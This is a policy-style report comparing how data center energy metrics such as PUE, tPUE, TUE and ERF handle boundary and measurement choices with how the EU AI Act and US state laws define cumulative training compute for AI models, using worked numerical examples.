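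The Green Grid developed partial PUE for cases like the container. It applies the usual division to one zone of a site:

Partial PUE = all energy used inside the zone ÷ energy used by IT equipment inside the zone

The container's partial PUE is 1,200 ÷ 1,000, or 1.20. Its supplier can publish that figure honestly, and the site's owner can publish 1.26 for the whole site. Partial PUE suits a company that sells or runs only part of a data center.

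The drawback is that readers may mistake a partial PUE for a full one. According to DatacenterDynamics, Jacqueline Davis of the Uptime Institute put the partial PUE of most direct liquid cooling systems at 1.02 to 1.03. A buyer who compared that range with another site's full PUE would be comparing one system with an entire building.

### Better fans, worse score

Servers traditionally contain several small, inefficient fans. By 2009, some manufacturers had begun to replace them with larger fans that cooled a whole rack. This reduced total power but raised PUE, because the fans now counted as overhead instead of IT equipment. A rule against misreporting would not have fixed this problem.

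Consider a site with 1,000 kW of IT load, including 100 kW of server fans, and 300 kW of overhead. Its operator replaces the server fans with rack fans that use 50 kW:

| | Server fans | Rack fans |
|---|---|---|
| IT equipment, including server fans | 1,000 kW | 900 kW |
| Rack fans | none | 50 kW |
| Other overhead | 300 kW | 300 kW |
| Total | 1,300 kW | 1,250 kW |
| PUE | 1.30 | 1.39 |
| tPUE | 1.44 | 1.39 |

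The site saves 50 kW, yet its PUE rises from 1.30 to 1.39. The operator could count the rack fans as IT equipment, but PUE would still rise to 1.32 (1,250 ÷ 950).

The last row shows Hamilton's alternative, total power usage efficiency or tPUE:

tPUE = total facility power ÷ power that reaches the chips, disks and other working components

For tPUE, Hamilton counted every fan and power conversion as overhead, wherever it was. In the example, which ignores power-supply losses, the working components need 900 kW both before and after the change. The tPUE falls from 1.44 (1,300 ÷ 900) to 1.39 (1,250 ÷ 900), so the saving shows up as an improvement.

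PUE can also improve when a site wastes more power. Suppose the operator of the original site lets the room get warmer, so the building's cooling equipment uses 30 kW less but the server fans speed up and use 40 kW more. The total rises to 1,310 kW and the IT load to 1,040 kW, so PUE falls from 1.30 to 1.26. The tPUE correctly gets worse, rising from 1.44 to 1.46.

Server fans still distort PUE. Babak Falsafi, a computer scientist at the Swiss university EPFL, wrote in Computer Architecture Today (2025) that fans use 5% to 15% of a server's power, depending on the load, and that the distortion grows as other overhead shrinks.

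The Green Grid's component list had classified equipment mainly by its location, so a fan counted as IT equipment if it was inside a server but as overhead if it was in the wall. Hamilton classified equipment by what it did, so an engineer could move a fan without changing its category. The same rule applied to power supplies, which IBM had moved from individual servers to the rack in its iDataPlex design.

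### Counting only what the operator controls

Two engineers defended the simpler metric in the comments under Hamilton's post. Mark Monroe, who was involved with the Green Grid but wasn't speaking for it, wanted to count only the losses that a data center manager could do something about. He argued that if the utility owns the transformer, the utility should account for its losses, which are already included in the price of electricity. He joked that Hamilton's approach could lead to counting losses all the way back to the fuel in the power plant.

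Monroe also thought that few operators could afford to measure power inside their servers, or needed to. If two servers have the same 80-watt processor, but one draws 140 watts at the plug and the other draws 210, a buyer can pick the first without knowing how much of the difference comes from fans.

Alan Goodrum of HP added that it made practical sense to draw the line between servers and cooling systems and improve each side separately, because different companies sell them and different departments often run them. Buyers could compare servers using tests of work done per watt, and compare buildings using PUE. Goodrum admitted that some changes, such as raising the room temperature, help one side and hurt the other, but he thought the simplicity was worth it.

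Hamilton accepted that an operator could leave out losses beyond its control if it used PUE only to track its own improvements. But managers and shareholders also saw PUE as a way to compare sites. If each site chose its own boundary, one with a PUE of 1.2 might have a less efficient design than one with a PUE of 1.35. Goodrum's boundary also moved, since vendors were already selling racks that took in 480 volts and contained their own UPS.

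For published figures, Hamilton's argument is better, because ownership can change while the equipment stays the same. An operator that sold its transformer to the utility could lower its PUE without saving any power. Monroe's suggestion that operators report how and where they took their measurements would help readers spot such cases, but it wouldn't let them convert one site's figure to the measurement method another site used.

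### Measuring inside the server

Monroe and Goodrum were right about the cost, however. To calculate tPUE, an operator has to know how much power reaches the chips. Hamilton suggested clipping a current meter around each wire that feeds a server's circuit board, leaving out the power for the fans. The operator would then subtract the losses in the voltage regulators, which reduce the voltage again just before the chips. Because the regulators sit on the board, the operator would have to rely on the manufacturer's efficiency figure, which usually applies at full power and overstates efficiency in normal use.

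TUE, which multiplies PUE by ITUE, the matching ratio for the inside of the IT equipment, arrived four years later. It is nearly the same as tPUE:

TUE = PUE × ITUE = total energy ÷ energy that reaches the computing components

Patterson, Poole and colleagues (2013), in *TUE, a new energy-efficiency metric applied at ORNL's Jaguar*, compared two imaginary data centers, each with 10,000 servers that do the same work. The first has cheap power supplies, voltage regulators and fans, while the second has efficient ones. Both buildings use 1.98 MW for cooling and other overhead:

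| | Cheap parts | Efficient parts |
|---|---|---|
| Power supply losses, per server | 58 W | 18 W |
| Voltage regulator losses, per server | 56 W | 38 W |
| Fans, per server | 18 W | 12 W |
| Processor, memory and other components | 198 W | 198 W |
| Total per server | 330 W | 266 W |
| PUE | 1.60 | 1.74 |
| ITUE | 1.67 | 1.34 |
| TUE | 2.67 | 2.33 |

The second site draws about 12% less power in total. PUE ranks it below the first, and TUE ranks it above.

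TUE still requires a list of what counts as computing. Patterson and colleagues counted processors and memory as computing, and fans, pumps and power supplies as overhead. Disk drives were harder to classify because much of a traditional drive's power goes into spinning the disk. For consistency, they counted all storage as computing. They treated status lights and the small controllers that monitor each server as overhead.

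TUE also keeps one of PUE's faults, since replacing processors with ones that use less power makes the score worse.

The group tried the metric on Jaguar, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee. Staff could measure power only at the switchboards that fed the cabinets and at the output of each cabinet's power supply. In January 2011, power averaged 5,260 kW at the switchboards and 4,210 kW at the power supply outputs. It then went through two more stages of conversion before reaching the chips.

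Vendors often knew how efficient those stages were but treated the figures as proprietary, so Patterson and colleagues used public information about other supercomputers to estimate a combined efficiency of 84%. At that efficiency, about 3,536 kW reached the components, for an ITUE of 5,260 ÷ 3,536, or 1.49. The building's PUE was 1.25, so Jaguar's TUE was 1.86. A national laboratory could therefore place its machine's TUE only within a fairly wide range, from about 1.77 if the true efficiency was 88% to about 1.95 if it was 80%.

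### Fuel, chilled water and on-site power

An operator can also lower its PUE by buying cooling from someone else. Suppose a site's servers use 10 MWh of electricity a day and its other equipment uses 0.5 MWh. Instead of running chillers, the site buys 10 MWh of chilled water from a local utility. If the operator counts only electricity, the site's PUE is 1.05, and the total leaves out most of the cooling.

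In January 2010, the US agencies and industry groups behind the Data Center Metrics Task Force agreed to base PUE on source energy, the fuel that must be burned to supply a given kind of energy. The global task force later gave each kind a fixed weight relative to electricity: 1.0 for electricity itself, 0.35 for natural gas and other fuels, and 0.4 for chilled water, hot water and steam from a local network.

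With these weights, the site above has a PUE of (10.5 + 10 × 0.4) ÷ 10, or 1.45. This closes the loophole, but the weight is a global average and can be too high. A neighboring site that produced the same cooling with 2.5 MWh of electricity would have a PUE of 1.30. The rules JEITA published allow regional weights for comparisons within a region, which would be more accurate but could give a site two PUEs.

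Sites that generate their own electricity need a further correction. Imagine a generator that turns 30 MWh of gas into 12 MWh of electricity, of which 10 MWh reaches the servers. A site that bought the same 12 MWh from the grid would have a PUE of 1.20. There are three ways to calculate the figure for the site with the generator:

- Counting the gas at full value gives 30 ÷ 10, or 3.0, because the total includes all the heat that the generator wastes.
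- Weighting the gas gives 10.5 ÷ 10, or 1.05, because this generator is more efficient than the weight assumes.
- Converting the servers' electricity at the same rate as the fuel gives 10.5 ÷ 8.75, or 1.20.

The global task force chose the third approach. It wanted PUE to describe what happens to electricity between the edge of the site and the servers, regardless of how the electricity was generated.

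Some generators also use their waste heat to make chilled water, so part of their fuel has to be counted as energy for cooling. The task force assigned 67% of the fuel to the main product, such as electricity, and 33% to the secondary one. It based this split on an Energy Star study of steam plants, acknowledged that data centers differ from those plants, and offered to reconsider if it received better data. The rule makes results consistent among operators who follow it, but their PUE depends partly on an assumption drawn from other equipment.

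In a later post that began "PUE is still broken and I still use it", Hamilton welcomed the decision to count every form of energy and the reminder to include lighting, which smaller operators often left out. But Hamilton could not see how to calculate the source energy of grid electricity from a changing mix of power plants. The fixed weights avoid that calculation by treating all grid electricity alike.

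### Credit for reused heat

Almost all the electricity that servers use turns into heat, and some operators sell that heat or give it away. Hamilton thought they should get credit for this. If a site with a PUE of 1.2 recovered 30% of the heat from inside the building, perhaps to warm greenhouses, Hamilton would subtract that energy from the total and report a PUE of 0.90. Hamilton wanted the industry to aim for a PUE below 1.0 before 2015.

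Monroe objected that an operator who extended the boundary to include a greenhouse to claim the credit would also have to count the energy the greenhouse used. The standard-setters also rejected the idea. A U.S. Department of Energy presentation used "my PUE is 0.8!" as an example of a claim the rules did not allow. The global task force reasoned that reusing heat elsewhere, though laudable, does not reduce the energy the data center needs.

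The Green Grid offered a separate metric instead. Patterson, Tschudi and colleagues (2010), in *ERE*, defined energy reuse effectiveness (ERE) and the energy reuse factor (ERF):

ERE = (total energy − reused energy) ÷ IT energy

ERF = reused energy ÷ total energy

ERE = (1 − ERF) × PUE

In their example, a data center takes in 35,000 kWh, delivers 20,000 kWh to its IT equipment and sends 6,000 kWh of heat to other buildings. Its PUE is 1.75, its ERF is about 0.17 and its ERE is 1.45. Hamilton's site would have an ERE of 0.90, the number Hamilton had wanted to call PUE.

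The paper also gave a test for whether to count the heat in ERE. If a site uses the heat to warm its own battery room, it needs less heating and its PUE falls, so claiming the heat in ERE as well would count the benefit twice. If the heat warms a cafeteria next door, PUE doesn't change and the heat counts towards ERE.

ERE can make an inefficient building look efficient. A site with a PUE of 2.0 that passes on half its energy as heat has an ERE of 1.0, which anyone used to PUE would read as excellent. The global task force adopted ERF rather than ERE and reported it alongside PUE, so readers can see both how much energy the site wastes and how much of its energy someone else uses.

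A newer dispute is over whether to count the electricity used by equipment that makes the heat usable. Heat from air-cooled servers is usually at 25–30°C, and from liquid-cooled servers at 40–48°C, according to *Data Centre Waste Heat and PUE Updates*, a paper from the European data center operators' association, EUDCA. Many heating networks need 60–90°C, so someone has to run a heat pump to raise the temperature. A 2025 draft revision of the international PUE standard would include the electricity used to export heat in the data center's total energy use.

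If a site with 10 MWh of IT energy and 2 MWh of overhead used another 2 MWh for heat pumps, its PUE would rise from 1.2 to 1.4 under the draft. EUDCA warned that operators would avoid heat reuse to keep their PUE low, especially because client contracts often include PUE. It wanted to assign the heat pump's electricity to the heating network, even when the pump is inside the data center, and noted that German law already leaves the heat pump out.

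EUDCA would do this by estimating the electricity the site would need for cooling alone. If one unit of electricity removes five units of heat, cooling adds 1 ÷ 5, or 0.20, to PUE. If the system that also exports heat removes only 2.5 units per unit of electricity, it would add 0.40, but EUDCA would assign the extra 0.20 to the heating network.

EUDCA represents companies that want lower scores, but its argument is similar to Hamilton's case against sorting fans by location. Leaving the heat pump out of PUE is fair as long as the heating network records the pump's electricity. Otherwise, nobody could tell whether the scheme uses more energy than it saves.

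### Why operators kept the simple ratio

Few organizations adopted the metrics that measured efficiency inside the server. By November 2013, *Total Power Usage Effectiveness* (Patterson, Hsu and Bailey, 2013) could list only one laboratory that had tested TUE and six institutions interested in trying it, most of them research centers with their own large computers. Data center landlords lacked the data for their customers' servers, and even the Jaguar team had trouble getting it for a machine at its own laboratory.

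Operators also had a commercial reason to stay with PUE. TUE and tPUE almost always give a higher number because they move items from IT load to overhead. In the fan example, the first operator to switch would have had to advertise 1.44 while its competitors still advertised 1.30. Switching would have made sense only if customers demanded it from every operator at once.

In March 2009, the Green Grid wrote rules for public claims about PUE, but according to Data Center Knowledge, only members could read them, and membership cost $5,000 a year. This made the rules harder to use, since customers who wanted to check a supplier's claim would have had to pay to see them.

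ERF was easier to adopt, because an operator can calculate it by measuring the heat that leaves the site and can keep its PUE. It is now an international standard. Plain PUE also remains in use, and *Is PUE Dead?* (Benitez, 2025), an article for the data center company Equinix, still recommends it for tracking a single facility over time.

AI developers can see more of their own computing than most data center landlords can see of their tenants'. A company that trains a model normally has records of the whole job, even if it rents the chips, so it could report training compute under a broad definition without measuring inside someone else's equipment. If it bought synthetic data or built on another company's model, the supplier would hold the records for that work, and the company would have the same difficulty as a landlord who can't measure a tenant's equipment.

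The fan problem could also recur if a standard listed the stages of training by name, because developers could move work into an unlisted stage, sometimes for good technical reasons. A definition based on what the computation does for the model would still cover that work.

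## Deciding which computation counts as training

Training an advanced AI model involves many separate computing jobs. A developer may run hundreds of small experiments, have an older model write practice problems, train the new model on them, train another model to grade the answers, and then test the result. Before the developer can report a total, someone has to decide which of these jobs to count.

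The EU has the most detailed rules. Under the AI Act's introductory text, cumulative training compute covers the work a developer does to make a model more capable before deploying it. Fine-tuning and the production of synthetic data count, as well as pre-training. An annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* turns this description into rules. The guidelines were issued in July 2025 and had not been replaced by May 2026.

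Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to fine companies that break the Act's rules on general-purpose models. Its AI Office sent developers the first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

### What the Commission counts

As a general rule, developers should include all compute that "contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities". The European Commission thought it couldn't write a complete list because methods change too quickly, so it gave examples:

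| Computation | Counted? | The Commission's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Updating the model's parameters | Yes | It falls directly under the general rule |
| Generating private synthetic data, including discarded samples | Yes | The developer needed every sample to find the good ones |
| Training other models whose weights the developer merges or reuses | Yes | None given |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No | It may look the same as other public data |
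| Evaluations and other tests | No | They only diagnose |
| Exploratory research and failed experiments | No | They help only through lessons people learn |
| Training a parent model used in distillation | No | None given |
| Training auxiliary models, such as reward models | No | None given |
| Recomputing activations to save memory | No | None given |

This wide count applies only to the 10^25 threshold for systemic risk. For the 10^23 threshold, which helps decide whether a model is general-purpose, developers count only the compute that directly contributes to parameter updates. A small company that buys synthetic data for a small model therefore doesn't have to find out how much computation went into generating the data.

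The rule on experiments improved between the draft and the final version. In April 2025, the AI Office's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission Guidelines* (2025) proposed to leave out everything before the main pre-training run, such as prototypes and small test runs. A developer could have hidden useful training by scheduling it before the main run. The final rule depends on how an experiment helps the model, regardless of when it takes place. James Hamilton had made a similar change to PUE when he classified fans by what they did instead of where they were.

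### How much the rules can change the total

Suppose a developer trains a model with 200 billion parameters on 7 trillion tokens. The model is dense, meaning that it uses all its parameters for every token. Training on a token takes a forward pass, in which the model makes a prediction, and a backward pass, which works out how to adjust the parameters. Together, they need about 6 operations per parameter:

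6 × (200 × 10^9) × (7 × 10^12) = 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP

Some of the training text comes from a larger model with 500 billion parameters. It writes 2 trillion tokens, and the developer keeps the best tenth. Writing text takes only forward passes, at about 2 operations per parameter for each token:

2 × (500 × 10^9) × (2 × 10^12) = 2 × 10^24 FLOP

The total depends on the rule:

| What the developer counts | Total FLOP | Above 10^25? |
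|---|---|---|
| Training and all generated samples (the EU rule if the data are private) | 1.04 × 10^25 | Yes |
| Training and only the samples it keeps | 8.6 × 10^24 | No |
| Training alone (the EU rule if the data are public) | 8.4 × 10^24 | No |
| Training, all samples, and the larger model's own training on 15 trillion tokens | 5.5 × 10^25 | Yes |

The finished model is the same in every row, but the highest total is more than six times the lowest. Under the EU rule for private data, the developer is over the threshold by 4%, which is within the 30% margin of error the Commission allows.

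### Synthetic data

It makes sense to count discarded samples, because selection helps make synthetic data good. A model that writes 100 solutions to a problem and learns from the best 10 will usually learn more than one that writes 10 and learns from them all. The rule gives developers a mild incentive to generate data with smaller models, since a 50-billion-parameter model could write the same number of tokens with a tenth of the compute a 500-billion-parameter model would use.

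An industry response to the draft, *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, asked the Commission to drop synthetic data from the count. It argued that developers rarely train on an entire synthetic dataset and can't isolate the compute that generated the part they use. Counting the discarded samples as well largely avoids this problem, since a developer can log the whole generation job without tracing individual samples. But a developer that generates one dataset for several models still has to decide which model's total should include that compute.

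Buyers of synthetic data have a harder problem, because they may not know how much the seller threw away. If a buyer received the 200 billion tokens in the example and assumed that the seller had kept everything, it would estimate 2 × 10^23 FLOP, a tenth of the true figure. Because of this difficulty, the AI Office's draft allowed reasonable estimates, as long as the developer documented its method.

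These amounts can be large enough to matter. Epoch AI reports that generating synthetic data for phi-4, a small language model, took about 25% of its pre-training compute, although it calls phi-4 a relatively extreme case. The share in the example is 24%.

The exclusion for public data makes sense for pages collected from the web, because a developer can't tell which of billions of pages an AI wrote, let alone how large that AI was. But a developer that generates data itself and then publishes it knows how much compute it used. The Commission's wording excludes both kinds of data, so a developer near the threshold could lower its total by putting its dataset online.

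It is unclear how well this would work. The developer in the example might publish the 200 billion tokens it kept but not the 1.8 trillion it discarded. Whether it crosses the threshold would then depend on whether the discarded tokens still count, since they would add 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP and raise its total from 8.4 × 10^24 to 1.02 × 10^25. Publishing good training data would help competitors as well as other researchers, which should discourage some developers from doing it just to lower their compute total.

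A compute standard could assign synthetic data of unknown origin a default amount of compute per token, much as the PUE rules assign purchased chilled water a fixed weight. It could require developers to report the actual compute used for synthetic data they generated themselves. The default would be somewhat arbitrary but more accurate than counting zero.

### Distillation

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, usually larger model, the parent. The student may learn from text the parent has generated or from the parent's logits, the scores it gives to every possible next token. Epoch AI's example is DistilBERT, an early student model that kept 97% of its parent's capabilities with 40% fewer parameters and 3% of the parent's training compute. More recently, Meta used a large model called Behemoth to train the smaller models in its Llama 4 family.

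Distillation uses compute to train the parent, run it to produce outputs, and train the student. The Commission clearly counts the student's training and excludes the parent's. It also counts compute used to generate private synthetic text, but it doesn't mention logits. Compute used to produce logits should count under the general rule, because logits improve the student. Suppose the 500-billion-parameter model in the example produced logits for all 7 trillion training tokens instead of generating new text. That would take 7 × 10^24 FLOP, and including it would raise the developer's reported total from 8.4 × 10^24 to 1.54 × 10^25 FLOP.

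The Commission gave no reason for excluding the parent's training, but there are good ones. A parent can have many students, and adding its training to each student's total would count the same operations many times. A developer that pays to use another company's model may not know how much compute went into it. Including the parent's training could also make a student seem more capable than it is. A student with one billion parameters would have 4.5 × 10^25 FLOP added to its total from the parent in the example, even if it could do little more than summarize emails.

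Excluding the parent model's compute from a distilled student's total lets a company train a very large parent, keep it in-house and sell a capable student with a low compute figure. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) points out that distillation separates a deployed model's abilities from the original training run.

The parent may still be regulated. At 4.5 × 10^25 FLOP, it is above the EU threshold, and according to the AI Act's introductory text, models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties, even if a company uses them only internally. But the student, which is the model customers use, would still be below the threshold, so nobody would have to evaluate it as a model with systemic risk unless the Commission designated it as one.

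The exclusion also applies when the parent and the student are the same model, as when a model learns from its own best answers. Read alone, the exclusion would let a developer omit all pre-training compute from its total by adding a round of self-distillation at the end. The rule that all parameter updates count prevents this.

A standard could have developers report the parent model's training compute separately from the student's total, just as data center operators report reused heat separately from PUE. Regulators could then distinguish a student of a very large model from a model trained from scratch.

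### Reward models

Reinforcement learning requires a way to score the model's attempts. A simple program can check the answer to an arithmetic problem, but it can't judge an essay or a long proof. For these, developers often train a reward model, which learns to give higher scores to better attempts. They may also train a value function, which estimates partway through an attempt how well it will turn out. The Commission excludes the compute used to train either one.

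This exclusion fits the general rule badly, because reward models clearly contribute to capabilities. In 2025, an OpenAI system earned a gold-medal score on the International Mathematical Olympiad problems. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI researchers credited the result to their reward models and a "universal verifier", a system for checking answers. Developers may generate millions of responses to train such models, which can take substantial compute.

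The Commission may have left out reward models because they are separate programs that customers never receive. If so, it classified the work by where it happens, as the early PUE rules did with fans. A developer that expects to use 1.05 × 10^25 FLOP could shift 10^24 of that from the main model to a better verifier. It would then report 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP, and the finished model might be just as good.

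The wording excludes only the training of a reward model. Running the model to score attempts also takes compute, which should probably count under the general rule. A new standard should state this explicitly, since a large reward model may score billions of attempts over a long training run.

### Tests, experiments and recomputation

Excluding evaluations avoids discouraging them, because a developer just below the threshold could otherwise stay there by testing less. The Commission also excludes red-teaming, in which people or programs try to make a model misbehave, but only when the work is purely diagnostic. If a developer trains the model on the failures that red-teaming finds, the general rule suggests that the developer should count the compute used to produce those examples.

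Leaving out experiments lets companies look for better methods without raising a model's total. But this exclusion can conflict with the rule on discarded samples. Suppose a developer fine-tunes its model five times with different settings, at 10^24 FLOP each, and releases the best version. The four rejected versions resemble failed experiments, which don't count. They also resemble the 90 rejected samples out of 100, which do count because the developer needed them to find the best 10. Counting the four versions would add 4 × 10^24 FLOP to the model's total.

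The phrase "lessons learnt by humans" may also work less well as AI research is automated. Suppose an AI system designs experiments, reads the results and changes the training code without anyone studying what it found. No person has learned a lesson, so on a literal reading the exclusion wouldn't apply. Two companies could then run the same experiments and report different totals because only one had automated its research.

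Recomputation is a way to save memory. During the forward pass, a chip stores intermediate results, called activations, for use in the backward pass. Storing them all takes a lot of memory, so developers often discard some and calculate them again later. In the example, recomputing all of them would add another forward pass for every token:

2 × (200 × 10^9) × (7 × 10^12) = 2.8 × 10^24 FLOP

Counting recomputation would raise the compute for training alone from 8.4 × 10^24 to 1.12 × 10^25, above the threshold. A developer with more memory could train the same model and stay below it. Excluding recomputation therefore prevents a hardware choice from changing the reported number.

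### Merged models and later versions

Developers sometimes combine models by averaging their weights, or start a new model from an old one's weights. The Commission counts the compute that went into all the reused weights. Without this rule, a developer could train a model in pieces and report only the compute for the last piece.

The rule can also make a merged model look more capable than it is. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, advised the Commission on how to define cumulative training compute. They warned that a merged model could be assigned the combined compute of two independently trained models without a proportional gain in capability. If each model took 6 × 10^24 FLOP to train, the merged model would count as 1.2 × 10^25, above the EU threshold, even if it were only slightly better than either. This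 could discourage merging, a useful technique that some companies routinely apply to parallel branches of a training run.

The Commission doesn't explain how to count branches that share a base. Suppose a developer spends 8 × 10^24 FLOP on pre-training, trains three copies separately for another 5 × 10^23 FLOP each, and averages them. Counting the base once gives a total of 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP, while counting it again for each copy gives 2.55 × 10^25. The lower figure is better because the developer performed the pre-training only once.

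The reverse problem arises when the branches stay separate. Once pre-training begins, the Commission treats everything a company does to its own model as part of the same model, even after release. A company might spend 7 × 10^24 FLOP on a base model, then 2 × 10^24 on a version for programmers and 2 × 10^24 on one for doctors. The total is 1.1 × 10^25, although each version took only 9 × 10^24 to produce. A standard could avoid this by counting, for each released version, only the operations that led to it.

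Other companies that modify the model fall under a different rule, which applies mainly when they use more than a third of the original compute. The April draft would have added the compute they used to the original total in some cases. The industry response objected that a company just below the threshold might then avoid making small safety improvements.

The same concern applies to a developer's own updates, but its importance depends on the kind of training. Erben and colleagues estimated that ordinary fine-tuning of Meta's Llama 3 405B took about 3.5 × 10^23 FLOP, or 1% of its pre-training compute. A similar update would push a model over the threshold only if it were already within about 1% of it. Reinforcement learning can use much more compute relative to pre-training, so leaving it out would be a bigger mistake.

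### The American definitions

California's SB 53 and New York's amended RAISE Act count the computation used for a developer's later changes to a model as well as for the original training run. Unlike the Commission's annex, their definitions don't mention synthetic data, distillation or recomputation, so companies have to decide for themselves whether these count as training. A state could later disagree with their decision.

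The table shows how five models would fare, assuming that their developers sell them in the EU and both states:

| Model | EU presumption of systemic risk | Frontier model in California and New York |
|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10^25 FLOP of training | Yes | No |
| 9.5 × 10^25 of training, plus 10^25 to generate private synthetic data | Yes | Unclear |
| 9.8 × 10^25 at release, plus 3 × 10^24 of reinforcement learning a year later | Yes, from the start | Only after the later training |
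| A student with 8.4 × 10^24, distilled from a parent with 2 × 10^26 | Not for the student | Not for the student |
| 1.2 × 10^26 operations, all on integers | No, on a literal reading | Yes |

The last row shows a gap in the AI Act, whose threshold covers only floating-point operations. The Commission counts these equally whatever their precision. The state laws count integer operations too. The difference rarely matters now because developers train most large models with floating-point numbers, but a future chip could make integer training attractive. The Commission could still designate a model trained that way, even if its official count were close to zero.

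The bill that New York lawmakers passed in June 2025 went further on distillation, also covering a student of a frontier model if the student's own computing cost more than $5 million. The student in the table would probably have qualified. Its 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP would take about 4.7 million chip-hours on Nvidia H100 chips running at half their peak speed, which would cost about $9 million at $2 an hour. The 2026 amendment dropped the clause.

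The original clause handled distillation neatly. It covered expensive student models distilled from very large ones without adding the parent model's compute to the student's. It would also have covered some narrow students, such as a translation tool, so it needed an exemption for models that had not inherited the parent's more worrying abilities.

Splitting the work between companies can also affect who has duties. Suppose one company trains an open model with 9.95 × 10^25 FLOP and another adds 10^24, for a total of 1.005 × 10^26. California defines a frontier developer by the compute that a company itself uses or intends to use, so neither company appears to qualify, although a single developer that did all the work would.

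None of these laws attaches duties to inference, the computation a finished model uses to answer questions. *Beyond Training* (2026) found the same in every compute threshold regime it compared. But reinforcement learning also involves a lot of inference, because the model has to write out its attempts before it can learn from them. The state laws mention reinforcement learning without specifying whether both parts count. Suppose a model with 200 billion parameters writes 1 trillion tokens of attempts and trains on a tenth of them. Writing takes 4 × 10^23 FLOP and learning takes 1.2 × 10^23, so a developer that counted only the learning would omit more than three-quarters of the computation.

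### Choosing between a list and a principle

The designer of a standard could either list the activities that count as training or state a general principle. The European think tank CERRE (2025) describes the AI Act's compute thresholds as a significant shift away from the law's original technology-neutral approach. A closed list would tie the law even more closely to current technology.

With a closed list, different people will usually get the same answer. If the list covered only pre-training, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, every accountant would report 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP for the example, however the developer had obtained its data. Smaller companies could apply such a list without a lawyer. But developers keep inventing activities that don't fit existing categories. Epoch AI notes that the makers of Kimi K2, a Chinese model, had AI models generate practice environments, including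 tools, tasks and grading rules. A list that named only synthetic text might miss most of that work.

A general principle would include the practice environments, but companies can apply it differently. Suppose the developer in the example uses a model with 70 billion parameters to read 30 trillion tokens of web text and select the best 7 trillion. This takes 4.2 × 10^24 FLOP. Better data improve the model, so under the Commission's general rule the developer should probably count the filtering, which brings the total to 1.26 × 10^25 FLOP. A competitor with an identical model might regard filtering as ordinary data preparation and report only the 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP used for training.

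Erben and colleagues tried to make the principle more precise. They would include computation by default and settle doubtful cases with two questions:

- Does it directly update the final model's parameters?
- Does it create inputs for the model that depend on the model's current state?

The computation counts if the answer to either question is yes. This rule would include self-play, in which a model learns from games or exercises against itself, because the training material changes as the model improves. It would exclude ordinary datasets that a developer could reuse for other models. The 2 trillion synthetic tokens in the example would probably not count, since the larger model could write them all before training began.

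Their test is shorter than the Commission's list, but distillation is still difficult to classify. Erben and colleagues count the computation a parent model uses to produce scores for the student to learn from. But if the training text is fixed, those scores don't depend on how much the student has learned, and the developer can save them for other students. By the second question alone, that computation would seem not to count.

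They would also let developers skip detailed tracking of techniques that together use less than 20% of total compute, because thresholds are usually a factor of ten apart. That is reasonable for a model far from a threshold. In the example, however, generating the synthetic data takes 19% of the total, and leaving it out would drop the model below the threshold.

Some proposals for international agreements would set a separate limit for post-training, the work that follows pre-training. One of the eight proposals compared in *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and cap post-training at 10^23 FLOP. The separate limit accounts for how much a little post-training can add to a model's abilities. But a developer could stay under it by moving some reasoning exercises into the final weeks of pre-training, so the line between the stages becomes more important.

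A reporting standard should define training with a general rule and a dated list of examples. The rule should cover computation that improves the model, whoever performs it and whatever the developer calls it. The list should settle common cases, such as discarded samples and shared base models. Computation not on the list should count until the regulator decides otherwise, so that companies have a reason to ask about new methods early.

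Erben and colleagues admit that their recommendations would probably have been different a year earlier, before reasoning training became common. Any list will need similar revisions, and regulators need data to know when to make them. The standard should therefore require developers to report the largest excluded items separately, even though these don't count towards the threshold. If the compute used to train reward models grew from 2% of the main total to 40%, a regulator would notice and could change the rule. Data center operators never had to publish how much power their server fans used, so outsiders could not tell how much the fans distorted any site's PUE.

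## Choosing where, when and how precisely to measure

Two developers can agree on which activities count as training and still report different totals if one takes the number from its logs and the other calculates it from a plan. Data center operators had a similar problem with PUE. After deciding what counted as IT equipment, they still had to choose where on the wiring to put the meter and how long to measure, and both choices changed the result.

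### Where to read the meter

In a typical data center, electricity passes through the UPS and then through power distribution units (PDUs), which split the supply among the racks and often lower its voltage, before it reaches the servers. Some of it is lost as heat at every stage. An operator who measures IT energy at the UPS therefore counts energy lost after that point as energy used by the servers.

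Measuring at the servers takes many more meters, so The Green Grid let operators choose among three levels. The table applies them to a site that draws 1,400 kW in total:

| Level | Where the operator reads IT energy | How often | Reading | PUE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, basic | UPS output | Monthly | 1,000 kW | 1.40 |
| 2, intermediate | PDU output | Daily | 980 kW | 1.43 |
| 3, advanced | Input of the IT equipment | Every 15 minutes | 960 kW | 1.46 |

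Moving the meter from the UPS to the servers raises this site's PUE by 0.06, although the site is no less efficient. The crudest method gives the best score, so an operator who cares about its ranking has a reason not to buy better meters.

Where the operator measures matters more at efficient sites. If 4% of the UPS output never reaches the servers, a PUE of 2.00 measured at the UPS output becomes 2.08 when measured at the servers, which is a small change. A PUE of 1.05 becomes 1.09, so the true overhead is nearly twice what the operator reported.

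ISO (2026) published the second edition of the international PUE standard in January. A late proof of that edition, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Data centres key performance indicators* (2025), has three categories that match The Green Grid's three measuring points. It recommends at least the middle category for new and modernized sites and accepts the basic one for existing sites. It also recommends that operators measure at the PDU or the equipment before they report a PUE of 1.15 or lower. This is sensible, because operators need better evidence where the error could be a large part of the result.

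Earlier advice was less consistent. The global task force's joint statement of February 2011 recommended measuring at the PDU output and set the UPS output as the minimum. According to Mission Critical's *The Green Grid's Original Gets a Sequel*, the US Department of Energy then planned to use the PDU method in its assessment tool, while the Environmental Protection Agency planned to use the UPS method in its own. An operator who entered the same site in both tools could get two different PUEs.

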